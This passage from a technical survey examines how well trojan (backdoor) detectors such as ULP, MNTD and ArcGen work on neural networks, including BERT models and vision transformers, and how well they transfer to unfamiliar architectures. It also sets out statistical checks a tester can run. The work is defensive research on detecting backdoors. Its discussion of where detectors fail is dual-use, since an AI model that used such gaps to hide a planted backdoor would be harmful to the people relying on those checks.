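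| Models | Clean | All classes to one target | Each class to a different target | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojAI, round 0 | 5.73 | 3.44 | – | – |
| MNIST | 1.06 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.918 | 0.894 | 0.974 | 0.973 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.269 | 0.243 | 0.285 | 0.270 |

When the trojan sends every class to one target, the margin is smaller in all four collections, by 40% on the TrojAI models, 20% on MNIST, 10% on Fashion-MNIST and only 3% on CIFAR-10. A smaller margin makes sense because the trigger needs a short path from everywhere to the target class. The larger effect on MNIST also fits the success of random queries there, although that result came from different models. Edraki and colleagues don't report the spread around these averages, so it is hard to tell how often a single trojaned model would stand out.

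A trojan that sends each class to a different target instead makes the margin about 6% larger than in clean models on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST. Edraki and colleagues suspect that the few poisoned images act as a regulariser and smooth the boundary.

This reversal makes it unlikely that MNTD simply measures the margin. If it did, the meta-classifier would have learned to associate a small margin with a trojan, because the only trojans in its reference models have a single target. Models with all-to-all trojans, which have larger margins, would then have received lower trojan scores than clean models, and the AUC on CIFAR-10 would have been below 0.5 instead of 0.99. The argument isn't conclusive, because the margins come from larger networks than the ones MNTD was tested on, but the idea that trojans shrink the margin is too simple.

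The shape of the boundary gave a more consistent result. For each of thousands of inputs, Edraki and colleagues took the direction in pixel space of the shortest path to the boundary. They scaled each direction to length 1 and made it a column of a matrix. The faster the singular values of that matrix fall off, the more the directions concentrate along a few axes. For two directions, the singular values are 1 and 1 if the directions are at right angles, 1.22 and 0.71 if they are 60 degrees apart, and 1.41 and 0 if they are identical.

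On the CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST models, they fell off faster in trojaned models than in clean ones, however the trojan changed the labels. A clean model needs different changes to misclassify different images. In a trojaned model, one shared direction works for many images. The trojan in effect biases the model's errors toward that direction, even on images that contain no trigger.

Edraki and colleagues based a detector on this. It takes 40 images per class, searches for a single change that makes the model misclassify them, and adds that change to the remaining images. If the model misclassifies at least half of those, the detector labels it trojaned. The detector classified 98.7% of the CIFAR-10 models correctly, more than either ULP or MNTD on the same collection. It also detected 99.4% of the CIFAR-10 trojans that send each class to a different target, despite their larger margins,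 so the agreement between directions seems to matter more than the distance.

This is good evidence that trojans change the boundary widely, but weaker evidence that tuned queries detect the change. The *Odyssey* detector uses gradients and clean images, and computes a new direction for each model. ULP and MNTD send the same inputs to every model, so they can detect a change only if it affects the answers similarly across trojans. Edraki and colleagues did not examine whether trojans have such a common effect.

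Training choices also change the boundary. Adding noise to the training images of both clean and trojaned CIFAR-10 models reduced the detector's accuracy to 84.6%. Accuracy was 61.1% on TrojAI models trained to resist adversarial inputs, which the researchers believe was partly because they had only five images per class. A query that measures the boundary may therefore also respond to how the model was trained.

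### Checks a tester can run

A tester who has trained the reference models knows which are trojaned, with what trigger and for which target class, and can use this knowledge to find out what a detector relies on. The simplest check is to replace the tuned queries with other inputs and retrain only the meta-classifier. Pixel noise alone is not enough. Structured synthetic images and ordinary photographs are fairer comparisons, and each kind of input needs several random draws. The tester can also shuffle the pixels of each tuned query, which keeps the colours but destroys the arrangement. If the shuffled query works nearly as well as the original, the spatial patterns in the query contribute little to detection.

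Retraining on shuffled labels can detect information leaking from the test models into the training. The tester randomly labels the reference models "clean" or "trojaned", tunes new queries, and tests them on held-out models with their true labels. Over many shuffles, the AUC should average 0.5. If it doesn't, there is a leak. The AUC on the training models is also worth recording, because it shows how easily the queries can memorise arbitrary labels. But shuffling can't show whether the original queries respond to differences in the training recipe between clean and trojaned models, because it breaks the labels' link to those differences as well as to the trojans.

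A tester can check the collage explanation directly using the trojaned models' target classes. For each query, the tester counts how many of these models give their own target class the highest score, then shuffles the target classes among the models at random and counts again. If the queries set off trojans, the first count should be clearly higher.

The tester can also stamp a model's own trigger onto a tuned query. If the answer then jumps to the target class, the plain query was not setting off the trojan, and the detector must have been using something else. Stamping another model's trigger in the same place shows how much any patch would change the answer. The trojans of Kolouri and colleagues affect only one source class, so the answer may not change simply because the query lacks features of that class. The tester should therefore also stamp the trigger onto a real image of the source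 class to confirm that it works.

The most important check compares groups of clean models trained with different settings. Qiu and colleagues in effect ran one version when they varied the number of training epochs, and the same can be done with the learning rate, batch size, added noise or amount of data. The finished detector should not be able to tell two such groups apart, so its AUC between them should be close to 0.5. It may well fail this check, because Oh and colleagues showed that tuned queries can identify the training algorithm and batch size of a digit classifier.

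The trained queries might also respond to differences in accuracy, since queries can rank classifiers by accuracy. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, clean CIFAR-10 target models classified 61.3% of images correctly, those with patch trojans 61.2% and those with blended trojans 59.5%. The 1.8-point drop might help expose the blended trojans, but the 0.1-point drop for patch trojans is far too small to explain their AUC of 0.92.

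Two groups of clean models are worth training for this comparison. For the first, the tester adds as many duplicates of ordinary images to the training set as a trojaned model has poisoned images, so that both kinds of model get the same amount of training. For the second, the added copies carry a trigger but keep their correct labels. These models are trained on triggers but don't learn to change their predictions in response, so they differ from trojaned models mainly in lacking the trojan. At 12 seconds per MNIST model, training 128 models for each group takes about 51 minutes in total. If the detector scores either group as high as trojaned models, the tester can add such models to the clean reference set and tune the queries again.

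## Testing the detector on an unfamiliar architecture

A tester often does not know the target's architecture, or has no reference models that share it. The tester can still compute a score, because both ULP and MNTD accept the outputs of any network with the required list of classes. Experiments are needed to show whether that score separates clean models from trojaned ones, and the published experiments differ in how unfamiliar the target is.

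| Test | Reference models | Target models |
|---|---|---|
| Variants of one family | one VGG-style network | VGG-style networks of other depths and widths |
| Across families | one VGG-style network | ResNets |
| Leave-one-out | five architectures | a sixth architecture |
| Mixed population | four architectures | the same four architectures |

Transfer between variants of the same family should be the easiest, because they share building blocks and differ only in size. Moving to another family also changes how the layers connect. A leave-one-out test uses more diverse reference models, so tuning might favor queries that do not depend on any single architecture. A mixed population involves no transfer, since the reference models include every architecture in the test, but a poor result there is easily mistaken for a failure of transfer.

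The choice of measure also matters, because a separate AUC for each architecture does not show whether scores shift between architectures. Suppose a detector gives clean models of architecture A scores of 1 and 2 and trojaned ones 3 and 4, and every score is 4 points higher for architecture B. The AUC is 1.0 within each architecture. If the tester pools the two, a trojaned model outscores a clean one in only 12 of 16 pairs, an AUC of 0.75. Accuracy at a fixed threshold also reveals the shift, since a threshold of 2.5, chosen on A, flags every model of B as trojaned and misclassifies half of them.

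### Litmus patterns on randomised networks

Kolouri and colleagues used German traffic signs to test ULP on variants of the architecture its patterns were trained on and on other architecture families. They took ten patterns trained on one fixed VGG-style network and ten trained on one fixed ResNet, and applied each set to networks with random dimensions. They trained 300 clean and 300 trojaned VGG-style targets, varying the depth, the number of convolutional kernels (the small filters that scan the image) and the number of units in the fully connected layers. They also trained 200 clean and 200 trojaned ResNets, varying the depth and the number of kernels.

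The patterns still worked on random variants of their own architecture family. They also worked on the other family, but with "some sensitivity loss", so Kolouri and colleagues recommend training the patterns on the same type of architecture as the target. They describe the size of the loss only as "some" and present the results as ROC curves, which plot the share of trojaned models caught against the share of clean models wrongly flagged.

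The size of any such loss also depends on the baseline. When the architectures matched, ten patterns reached an AUC of 0.90 on the VGG-style networks and 0.96 on the ResNets. Suppose the VGG-trained patterns scored 0.88 on ResNets. That would be 0.02 below their score on VGG-style networks, but 0.08 below the score of ResNet-trained patterns on ResNets. The second difference is the one that matters to a tester, because it measures how much ResNet reference models would have improved detection.

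The two families were also more alike than their names suggest. Kolouri and colleagues put a spatial transformer in front of both fixed networks. This module learns to shift, rotate and scale the image before the remaining layers process it. If the randomised networks kept the module, as seems likely, then every query passed through the same kind of first stage in every model. The classes and training images were also the same. The result is good evidence that the patterns do not depend on one exact network, but it supports a narrower claim than the one in the paper's discussion, which calls the approach "agnostic to the network architecture".

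The test has enough target models to make a 0.05 drop in AUC clearly visible. Around an AUC of 0.90, the standard error is about 0.013 with 300 models of each kind and 0.016 with 200.

### MNTD with one architecture left out

Xu and colleagues ran the leave-one-out test on a harder task, telling dogs from cats in ImageNet photographs. The dataset has 20,000 training images, of which the attacker held 50% and the tester 10%. The researchers raised the tester's share from the usual 2% because ImageNet models are more difficult to train.

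The experiment used six well-known image networks and held out one at a time. For each held-out architecture, the attacker trained 16 clean and 16 trojaned targets, and the tester trained 32 clean and 32 trojaned reference models for each of the other five. The trojans in the targets came from the same random mixture as those in the reference models, so the experiment changed the architecture but not the kind of trojan.

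| Held-out architecture | AUC | Pairs ranked correctly, of 256 | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.813 | 208 | 0.077 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.840 | 215 | 0.072 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.898 | 230 | 0.058 |
| DenseNet-169 | 0.820 | 210 | 0.076 |
| MobileNet v2 | 0.879 | 225 | 0.063 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.859 | 220 | 0.068 |

The AUCs come from Xu and colleagues. Pairing each of the 16 trojaned models with each of the 16 clean models gives 256 pairs, and each published AUC is a whole number of pairs divided by 256, so the pair counts can be calculated from the AUCs.

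The number of reference models is uncertain. Five architectures with 64 models each make 320, but Xu and colleagues give the total as 640. They may have trained 64 clean and 64 trojaned models per architecture, or 640 may be a mistake. They later repeat the figure of only 64 models per architecture, which makes 320 more likely. They expect that more reference models would improve the results, as happened on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

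Four of the six held-out architectures had a close relative among the reference models. When ResNet-18 was the target, for example, ResNet-50 was still in the training pool. The average AUC for these four is 0.843, against 0.869 for MobileNet and GoogLeNet, which had no close relative. The difference is too small to mean much, but it gives no sign that the detector relied on having trained on a related architecture.

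The experiment lacks a control, because Xu and colleagues do not report MNTD's score on dogs and cats when the reference models include the target's architecture. If that score were 1.00, the unfamiliar architecture would have lowered it by about 0.15. If it were only 0.87, the architecture would have made almost no difference, and the moderate scores would come from the task itself. The task is probably harder than MNTD's usual ones because the networks are much larger and there are few reference models of each kind. Each query also returns just two probabilities, which add up to one, so ten queries yield only ten independent numbers.

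### How much 32 target models can tell

The standard errors in the table come from a common approximation, the Hanley–McNeil formula. For an AUC of *A*, measured on *m* trojaned and *n* clean models, it is

SE² = [*A*(1 − *A*) + (*m* − 1)(*Q*₁ − *A*²) + (*n* − 1)(*Q*₂ − *A*²)] / (*m*·*n*)

with *Q*₁ = *A*/(2 − *A*) and *Q*₂ = 2*A*²/(1 + *A*). *Q*₁ approximates the chance that two random trojaned models both outscore the same clean one, and *Q*₂ the chance that one trojaned model outscores two random clean ones.

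These terms are needed because the 256 pairs are not independent. Each model belongs to 16 pairs, so one clean model with an unusually high score can put all 16 of its pairs in the wrong order. For ResNet-18, *A* is 0.8125, *A*² is 0.660, *Q*₁ is 0.684 and *Q*₂ is 0.728. The numerator is 0.152 + 15·0.024 + 15·0.068, or about 1.54. Dividing by 256 gives 0.0060, whose square root is 0.077. Treating the pairs as independent would give 0.024, less than a third of that.

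A 95% interval for ResNet-18 therefore runs from about 0.66 to 0.96. The detector would be of little practical use at 0.66, but at 0.96 it would match most results on familiar architectures. Guessing would not plausibly explain the six AUCs. A detector that guessed would average 0.5 with a standard error of 0.10 on this many models, and even the lowest AUC is three standard errors above that.

The differences between the architectures could be due to chance, so they do not show that MNTD transfers better to DenseNets than to ResNets. DenseNet-121, the best, and ResNet-18, the worst, differ by 0.086, with a standard error of 0.097. The six values have a standard deviation of 0.034, which is less than chance alone would usually produce given individual standard errors of around 0.07.

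The average, 0.852, is more reliable. Its standard error is about 0.028 if the six results are independent, which puts it between roughly 0.80 and 0.91. The results are not quite independent, because any two of the six detectors share four training architectures. Xu and colleagues would have needed about 190 clean and 190 trojaned targets of each architecture to measure a single AUC of 0.85 with a standard error of 0.02.

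### Four architectures in one collection

Edraki and colleagues, who are often cited for the view that litmus patterns fail across architectures, ran their comparison on the CIFAR-10 part of their collection. It contains more than 1,000 models with four architectures: DenseNet, GoogLeNet, VGG19 and ResNet18. They trained ULP and MNTD on 80% of the models and tested them on the remaining 20%.

| Detector | Trojaned models caught | Accuracy |
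|---|---|---|
| ULP, ten patterns | 51.8% | 68.6% |
| MNTD, "white-box" | 85.0% | 92.5% |
| MNTD, "black-box" | – | 64.2% |
| Neural Cleanse | 40.8% | 66.8% |
| Edraki and colleagues' detector | 97.6% | 98.7% |

About half of the models are trojaned, so flagging none of them would give an accuracy of about 50%. ULP caught half of the trojaned models and, judging by its precision of 0.78, wrongly flagged about 15% of the clean ones. The reported spread around its hit rate is 36 percentage points, so its results seem to have varied widely between runs.

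Edraki and colleagues believe ULP did poorly because of its weakness in finding patterns for "cross architecture models", but their experiment does not isolate that cause. They report no held-out architecture, so the reference models presumably included all four architectures in the test. If architecture was the problem, the difficulty was in finding ten patterns that suit four known architectures at once, not in handling an unknown one.

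The test conditions also differed in other ways from those under which ULP had reached an AUC of 1.00 on CIFAR-10. Kolouri and colleagues had used trojans that affect one source class, with the trigger in a corner. For the newer collection, Edraki and colleagues used more trigger patterns, placed them at random positions, and changed the labels in several ways. They also poisoned a smaller share of the images and added background noise to make the trojans less likely to go off by accident.

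They also reran ULP on the Tiny-ImageNet models that Kolouri and colleagues had published, and it classified 96.5% correctly, close to the original 95.8%. A faulty implementation is therefore unlikely to explain the 68.6%. Random trigger positions are also unlikely to explain it fully, because the Tiny-ImageNet triggers have them too. But those models have one architecture and one kind of trojan, so the mix of architectures and the mix of trojans both remain plausible causes. Training ULP separately on each of the four CIFAR-10 architectures, with the same variety of trojans, would have distinguished them. If its accuracy had stayed near 69% on each, the mix of architectures would not have been the cause.

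MNTD scored 92.5%, so learned queries can cope with the same mixture. Its meta-classifier has two layers where ULP has one, which might help with more varied trojans as well as more varied architectures. However, how to interpret this score depends on what Edraki and colleagues changed to use MNTD as a "white-box" detector. They say the change makes the comparison fair, but do not explain it where they report the scores. White-box MNTD may have been trained on models from the collection itself, and black-box MNTD on reference models that the tester had made separately. If so, the drop from 92.5% to 64.2% would be a real failure of transfer, but the architecture would be only one of several differences between the reference models and the targets.

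Changing the trigger can affect accuracy at least as much as changing the architecture. When Edraki and colleagues tested the detectors on new CIFAR-10 models whose triggers were colour filters over the whole image, MNTD's accuracy was 61.4% and ULP's was 62.9%. On models trained with added noise, MNTD scored 71.9% and ULP 60.9%. They present these as tests of new triggers and training methods, not of new architectures. If the networks were of the same four kinds as before, the unfamiliar trigger alone lowered MNTD's accuracy by about 31 points.

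### Newer benchmarks and transformers

The most recent comparison with a learned-query detector is in *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Mirzaei, Ansari and colleagues, 2025), which tests a new method against earlier detectors, including MNTD, on five image datasets. The new method requires access to the target model's internals. It takes images unlike the training data and measures how far small changes to them can raise the model's confidence. For each dataset and type of trojan, there are 160 clean models and 160 trojaned ones, 20 for each of eight attacks. The published table covers ResNet18 networks.

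When the trojan sent all classes to one target, MNTD's accuracy ranged from 54.4% to 65.2% across datasets and averaged 58.1%. On models trained to resist adversarial inputs, it ranged from 48.8% to 55.9%. The new method averaged 90.7% and 87.3% in the same two settings.

Mirzaei and colleagues remark that MNTD struggles with architectures it was not trained on, but their table is weak evidence for this. They ran each baseline's publicly released code. If they kept the small networks that MNTD normally uses as reference models, ResNet18 was an unfamiliar architecture and the test did involve transfer. If they trained ResNet18 reference models instead, the low scores must have another cause. In either case, the attacks could explain the low scores, because some of them warp the image slightly, shift its colours or compute a different trigger for every image. MNTD's formula for stamping a fixed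 pattern onto an input produces none of these.

The scores for all-to-all trojans are harder to interpret because they may not be ordinary accuracy, so MNTD's average of 23.8% should not be read as evidence about architecture. If it is accuracy, it is far below the 50% that guessing would achieve on equal numbers of clean and trojaned models, and reversing every verdict would score 76.2%. Neural Cleanse scored 23.1%, although Mirzaei and colleagues set it to aim for 5% false alarms. At that rate, a detector that caught no trojans would still score 47.5% on a balanced set. Either the false alarms were far more frequent than intended, or the percentages measure something else, such as the share of trojaned models caught.

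Transformers differ more from the networks ULP was designed for. They process an input as a sequence of pieces, and their attention layers compute how much each piece should draw on every other. *Attention Hijacking in Trojan Transformers* (Lyu, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) covers BERT models, which classify text, and vision transformers, which cut an image into patches. The collection has 1,300 text models in three sentiment tasks and 1,200 image models, 600 each for MNIST and CIFAR-10. Half of each group is trojaned.

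ULP's AUC was 0.62 on one set of text models, 0.58 on the other two, and 0.54 on both sets of vision transformers. The image triggers were small patterns at a fixed place, much like those that ULP detects almost perfectly in convolutional networks. Lyu and colleagues designed a detector for transformers that inspects the attention weights inside the model, and its AUC was between 0.95 and 0.99. They say the image baselines failed because those methods were designed for convolutional networks.

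This result has two possible explanations. The patterns may have been tuned on convolutional networks and failed to transfer to transformers, or they may have been tuned on transformers, in which case tuning itself failed to find useful queries. The task as Lyu and colleagues define it supplies labelled clean and trojaned models for training, which makes the second explanation more likely. It would also be the more serious problem for ULP, because collecting reference models of the right architecture would not solve it.

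The AUCs may also understate how well ULP ranked the models. In four of its five results, the AUC equals the accuracy to two decimals, as it would if the AUC were computed from yes-or-no verdicts on equal numbers of clean and trojaned models. An AUC computed from the underlying scores could well have been higher. The text models add a further complication because ULP tunes pixels and needs some adaptation before it can query them.

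### The TrojAI rounds

Both detectors also have results on TrojAI, the series of detection contests, whose models vary in architecture. Edraki and colleagues report these accuracies in per cent:

| Round | ULP | MNTD | Neural Cleanse | Edraki and colleagues' detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.5 | 65.1 | 65.0 | 85.0 |
| 1 | 56.9 | 57.5 | 57.7 | 83.4 |
| 2 | 54.0 | 49.0 | 57.1 | 73.0 |
| 3 | 53.4 | 46.6 | – | 61.1 |

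ULP and MNTD did somewhat better than guessing in round 0 but no better than guessing by round 3. The variety of architectures may not fully explain this decline, because the rounds also became harder in other ways. Models in rounds 0 and 1 have five classes, while those in round 2 have between 5 and 25, and neither ULP nor MNTD can handle a varying number of classes without some modification. In round 3 the models were also trained to resist adversarial inputs, and every detector with a score for that round did worse than in round 2.

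Neural Cleanse analyses each model separately and uses no reference models, so an unfamiliar architecture cannot cause it to fail. Yet it was within 3 points of MNTD in rounds 0 and 1, so at least part of what made these models difficult seems to affect detectors that involve no transfer.

Baseline scores also vary with who runs the baseline. Mirzaei and colleagues report 75.1% for Neural Cleanse in round 0 and 72.2% in round 1, respectively 10 and 14 points higher than Edraki and colleagues found. The two groups may have used different thresholds or different parts of each round. These gaps are larger than many of the differences between methods in such tables.

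A detector can also score low when all the models share one architecture. On one such set of Tiny-ImageNet models, MNTD scored 53.4%, while ULP scored 96.5%.

### Measuring the effect of the architecture alone

None of these experiments both varies only the architecture and reports the size of the loss in figures. A suitable design needs two detectors and one set of targets. For families A and B, the tester trains one detector on A and another on B, with the same triggers, target classes, training images and number of reference models, and then runs both on new models of family B. The loss due to the architecture is

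AUC(trained on B, tested on B) − AUC(trained on A, tested on B)

Testing both detectors on the same targets matters because the trojans may be easier to detect in one family than in the other. Repeating the test with A and B swapped shows whether transfer works equally well in both directions.

The matching control for a leave-one-out test is a detector that also trains on the held-out architecture. Both detectors should train on the same total number of reference models, so that the control does not benefit from extra data. In the dog-and-cat experiment, that would mean about 53 models for each of six architectures instead of 64 for each of five. A third detector, trained only on the target's architecture, would show whether mixing architectures itself makes detection worse. That question arose from the CIFAR-10 comparison by Edraki and colleagues, which could not settle it.

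Around 200 clean and 200 trojaned targets are enough to detect a moderate drop in AUC. If the AUC falls from 0.90 to 0.85, the standard errors are 0.016 and 0.019, so the drop of 0.05 is twice its standard error of 0.025. This calculation assumes that the two results are independent. Both detectors score the same targets, so their errors will probably be correlated, and the true standard error of the difference should be smaller.

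## Why detection fails on an unfamiliar architecture, and what helps

Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) come close to such a controlled comparison in *ArcGen*. They trained MNTD, ULP and their own detector, ArcGen, on traffic-sign models with eight sets of reference architectures. The largest set contained SENet18, ResNet18, MobileNetV2 and a simple network with four convolutional layers. Four of the smaller sets each left out one of these. The table gives the AUC on each architecture with and without that architecture in the reference set.

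| Target architecture | MNTD | ULP | ArcGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network | 0.53 → 0.98 | 0.58 → 0.95 | 0.89 → 0.99 |
| SENet18 | 0.72 → 0.88 | 0.52 → 0.73 | 0.87 → 0.97 |
| ResNet18 | 0.85 → 0.94 | 0.64 → 0.72 | 0.96 → 0.98 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.57 → 0.87 | 0.55 → 0.63 | 0.94 → 0.99 |

Leaving the tested architecture out of the reference set lowered the score by an average of 0.25 for MNTD, 0.18 for ULP and 0.07 for ArcGen. The largest set also had more reference models, but that explains little of the difference. No set included ShuffleNetV2 or EfficientNetB0. On ShuffleNetV2, MNTD averaged 0.70 with three reference architectures and scored 0.75 with four. On EfficientNetB0, it went from 0.59 to 0.56.

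### A false alarm in the two-pixel example

In the two-pixel example, one step of tuning moved the query to about (0.19, 1.03). On this query, the clean model, *z*₁, returned 0.19, and the trojaned model, *z*₁ + 3·*z*₂, returned 3.28. Suppose a clean model of another architecture also responds strongly to the second pixel and returns *z*₁ + 2.5·*z*₂. Its output is about 2.76 and its score is σ(2.76) = 0.94, which is a false alarm. Adding the constant −0.31, which the meta-classifier learned in the same step, lowers the score only to 0.92.

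The right remedy depends on what a trojan does in the new architecture, and the clean model alone can't reveal that. Here are three possibilities for a trojaned model of the new architecture:

| Trojaned model | Output | Difference from the clean 2.76 | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| *z*₁ + 5.5·*z*₂ | 5.85 | +3.1 | a new threshold |
| *z*₁ + *z*₂ | 1.22 | −1.5 | a retrained meta-classifier |
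| 4·*z*₁ + 2.5·*z*₂ | 3.33 | +0.6 | a new query |

In the first row the trojan adds 3·*z*₂, as before, so trojaned models still score higher and only the dividing line is in the wrong place. In the second row the trojan weakens the response to the second pixel. The query still separates the two models, but the trojaned one now scores lower, which the meta-classifier treats as a sign of a clean model. In the third row the trojan acts through the first pixel, which tuning had reduced to 0.19, so the scores differ by only 0.6. Variation among real clean models could easily hide a difference that small.

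### Outputs on a different scale

Two models can agree on every label and still produce logits of different sizes. Doubling the logits 4, 1 and −1, for example, raises the probability of the first class from 0.946 to 0.997.

ULP's single-layer classifier computes a weighted sum **w**·**r** + *b* of the list of logits **r**. Suppose that moving to the new architecture turns every **r** into *a*·**r** + **c**, with the same positive *a* and the same **c** for all models. The sum becomes *a*·(**w**·**r**) + **w**·**c** + *b*, which ranks the models in the same order. The AUC within the new architecture is therefore unchanged, and only the threshold is wrong. With probabilities or a two-layer meta-classifier, the order can also change.

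Shifts of this kind do occur. On CIFAR-10 models with patch triggers, ArcGen's AUCs for six separate architectures average 0.88, but Yang and colleagues report an AUC of only 0.80 when all the models are pooled. Typical scores must therefore differ between architectures, even though ArcGen was designed to prevent this. But a uniform shift cannot explain the losses on traffic signs, because each of those AUCs was calculated within a single architecture.

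If clean models of the new architecture all score unusually high or low, but the AUC within that architecture is about as good as on familiar ones, only the scale of the scores has changed.

### Queries that fit only some architectures

Tuning changes each pixel of a query according to how the reference models respond to it. A network with a different arrangement of layers may respond to other pixels, so the query can lose its effect even if the network has learned the same task.

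The transfer of adversarial patterns between networks is only partial evidence that tuned queries will keep some of their effect on an unfamiliar architecture. A pattern made to fool one network often fools others trained on the same task, though usually less reliably when the architectures differ. Universal perturbations, the single patterns that inspired ULP, also transfer to some extent. But an adversarial pattern succeeds whenever it pushes an image into any wrong class, so a rough match between two networks is enough. A query has to produce different outputs in clean and trojaned models, so even one that transfers strongly is useless for detection if it shifts both by the same amount.

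In this literature, "transfer" can also mean that a perturbation works across images within one model. *TOP* (Huster and Ekwedike, 2021) found that a perturbation computed for one image changes the labels of other images more often in trojaned models than in clean ones. This finding is not evidence about transfer between architectures.

An AUC well below 0.5 is the clearest sign that queries can mislead. When Yang and colleagues trained ULP on the simple network, SENet18 and ResNet18, its AUC on EfficientNetB0 was 0.32 for patch triggers and 0.31 for blended ones. Even with only 64 clean and 64 trojaned targets, 0.32 would be almost four standard errors below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The patterns separate clean models from trojaned ones, but they tend to score the clean models as more suspicious, as in the second row of the toy example.

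Some architectures also seem difficult for reasons unrelated to transfer. Yang and colleagues tested MM-BD, which uses no reference models and looks for a class whose logit can rise unusually far above the others. On EfficientNetB0 it scored 0.49 for traffic signs and 0.45 for CIFAR-10, and on three vision transformers it scored between 0.47 and 0.53. But ArcGen reached 0.90 on the EfficientNetB0 traffic-sign models with MobileNetV2, SENet18 and ResNet18 as references, so the trojans in those models do leave traces in the outputs, and whether a detector finds them depends on what it trained on.

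A tester can check whether the queries are causing the failure by retraining the meta-classifier on models of the new architecture, once with the tuned queries and once with ordinary images. If the ordinary images work at least as well, the tuned queries have lost their advantage on that architecture.

### Input size and preprocessing

A model may resize each image or rescale its pixels before the first layer. This has little effect on natural photographs, but tuned queries may depend on fine detail. If averaging shrinks a row of pixels with values 0, 1, 0, 1 to half its length, the result is 0.5, 0.5, which no longer contains the pattern. An interface that accepts only image files also clips values outside the permitted range, such as the 1.03 in the toy query.

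A mismatch in rescaling changes pixel values across the whole image. Suppose the tester should subtract 0.5 from each pixel and divide the result by 0.25 before sending it to the target model. A pixel of 0.9 should then be sent as 1.6. If the tester sends 0.9 instead, the model processes it as a pixel of 0.725.

The experiments on architecture transfer provide almost no evidence about whether preprocessing causes detection to fail. Yang and colleagues, for example, adapted all their ImageNet networks to images of 224 by 224 pixels, so preprocessing is unlikely to explain their results. It could still make detection worse when the target network comes from an unknown source.

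A tester can catch a rescaling mistake by measuring the model's accuracy on a few labelled photographs, which will be lower than the seller claims if the rescaling is wrong. This check does not detect harmless-looking resizing inside the model. To test the effect of that resizing, the tester can resize the queries in the same way, feed them to the reference models and see whether the AUC falls.

### A different number or order of classes

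Like MNTD and ULP, ArcGen accepts only models with the same number of classes as its reference models, and Yang and colleagues say it needs retraining for any other number. Padding a shorter list of outputs with zeros would give the meta-classifier an input of the right length, but its training did not include padded inputs.

A different class order is harder to notice than a different number of classes, because the output still has the right length. If the target model's logit for "stop" is in the position where the reference models have "yield", the meta-classifier applies its weights to the wrong logits. Kahana and colleagues also assume that the order of outputs is consistent across models.

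An experiment by Yang and colleagues suggests that class order may matter less than expected. They trained ArcGen on models for ten ImageNet classes and tested it on models for ten different ones. With patch triggers, changing the classes lowered the mean AUC from 0.91 to 0.89 on the three reference architectures and from 0.86 to 0.78 on five unfamiliar ones. Shuffling the classes should do no more harm than replacing all of them. The target class of each trojan was random in these models, so the detector was unlikely to learn to treat any one output differently. Shuffling could do more harm to a detector whose reference models favour certain target classes.

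The tester can check the order of the outputs with one labelled image per class. If the highest output is consistently in the wrong place, the tester can rearrange the outputs before passing them to the detector.

### Clean models that differ from each other

Even with the right inputs and classes, the outputs of two clean models with different architectures may differ more than those of a clean and a trojaned model with the same architecture. Yang and colleagues plotted the output lists that MNTD and ULP collect from traffic-sign models, and the models formed separate clusters by architecture. They used t-SNE, which keeps close neighbours together on a plane but does not preserve the distances between clusters. The plots therefore show that outputs differ by architecture, but not whether this difference is larger than the one between clean and trojaned models.

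Accuracy is a rough guide to how much models differ, and it varied more between architectures than between clean and trojaned models. On traffic signs, the average accuracy of clean models ranged from 92.3% for the simple network to 97.0% for ResNet18, a spread of 4.7 points, while clean and trojaned targets differed by only 0.4 points. On CIFAR-10, the spread was 6.8 points and the difference was 3.4. Queries can pick up differences in accuracy, so a detector trained on one architecture could easily mistake a change of architecture for a trojan.

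A difference between architectures, however large, affects detection only if it changes the meta-classifier's final score. In the toy example, a clean model that returned *z*₁ + 0.1 would be harmless because the meta-classifier gives that difference no weight. The tester should therefore compute two AUCs from the same scores, one between clean models of the two architectures and one between clean and trojaned models of the familiar architecture. If the first is as far from 0.5 as the second, the detector separates the two architectures as well as it separates trojaned models from clean ones.

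### Several architectures among the reference models

Training the detector on more than one architecture is the remedy with the most direct evidence from trojaned models, but the choice of architectures matters as much as their number.

In the toy example (first row of the table), the clean models of the two architectures respond to the second pixel with 0 and 2.5, and the trojaned models with 3 and 5.5. A threshold between 2.5·*z*₂ and 3·*z*₂, plus the common *z*₁, classifies all four correctly. The usable gap has shrunk from 3·*z*₂ to 0.5·*z*₂, but the false alarm is gone. If the new clean model had responded with 3.5, it would have scored above the old trojaned model, and no single threshold would have worked. The detector would then have needed another query to identify the architecture.

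In Yang and colleagues' experiments, three reference architectures generally worked better than two. They note that adding more does not always help and leave the reason to future work, but their results suggest that the reason is the simple network. Two pairs of reference sets differ only in whether they include it, which allows twelve comparisons across three detectors and two unfamiliar architectures. Adding it lowered the AUC in eleven of them, including a drop from 0.90 to 0.73 for ArcGen on EfficientNetB0. Perhaps trojans in the simple network are so easy to detect that tuning produces queries that work only on that network.

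This may also explain why MNTD averaged 0.85 on unfamiliar architectures in Xu and colleagues' dog-and-cat experiment, where all six architectures were full-sized image networks. A tester should choose reference architectures that resemble the likely targets, even if a tiny network would take less compute to train.

Training on a mixture of architectures can also make detection worse on familiar ones. Adding the simple network to a training set of ResNet18 and MobileNetV2 models lowered ULP's score on ResNet18 from 0.78 to 0.68, while MNTD's rose slightly, from 0.92 to 0.93. ULP's single layer has to use the same weighted sum for every architecture, whereas MNTD's second layer can treat them differently, which would explain the different results.

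### Dropout on the reference models

Kolouri and colleagues used random dropout in the reference models to try to add variety without training more architectures. Each time a reference model is used, dropout changes the network slightly. They liken this to rotating or shifting images so that a classifier learns to ignore such changes. They do not report results without dropout, so their experiments do not show whether it helped.

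The nearest test is ArcGen's "architecture randomisation", which sets random individual weights of a reference model to zero instead of switching off neurons. For patch triggers, it raised ArcGen's AUC from 0.79 to 0.84 on ShuffleNetV2 and from 0.92 to 0.94 on MobileNetV2, but left it at 0.62 on EfficientNetB0. For blended triggers, it raised AUC only on ShuffleNetV2, by 0.04.

Such modest gains make sense, because removing neurons or weights imitates a narrower network but does not add layers, shortcut connections or attention. It is most likely to help with targets of the same family in other sizes, and litmus patterns already transferred well to those. Removing too many neurons or weights also damages the trojan, so the label "trojaned" is no longer true.

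### Removing the architecture from the features

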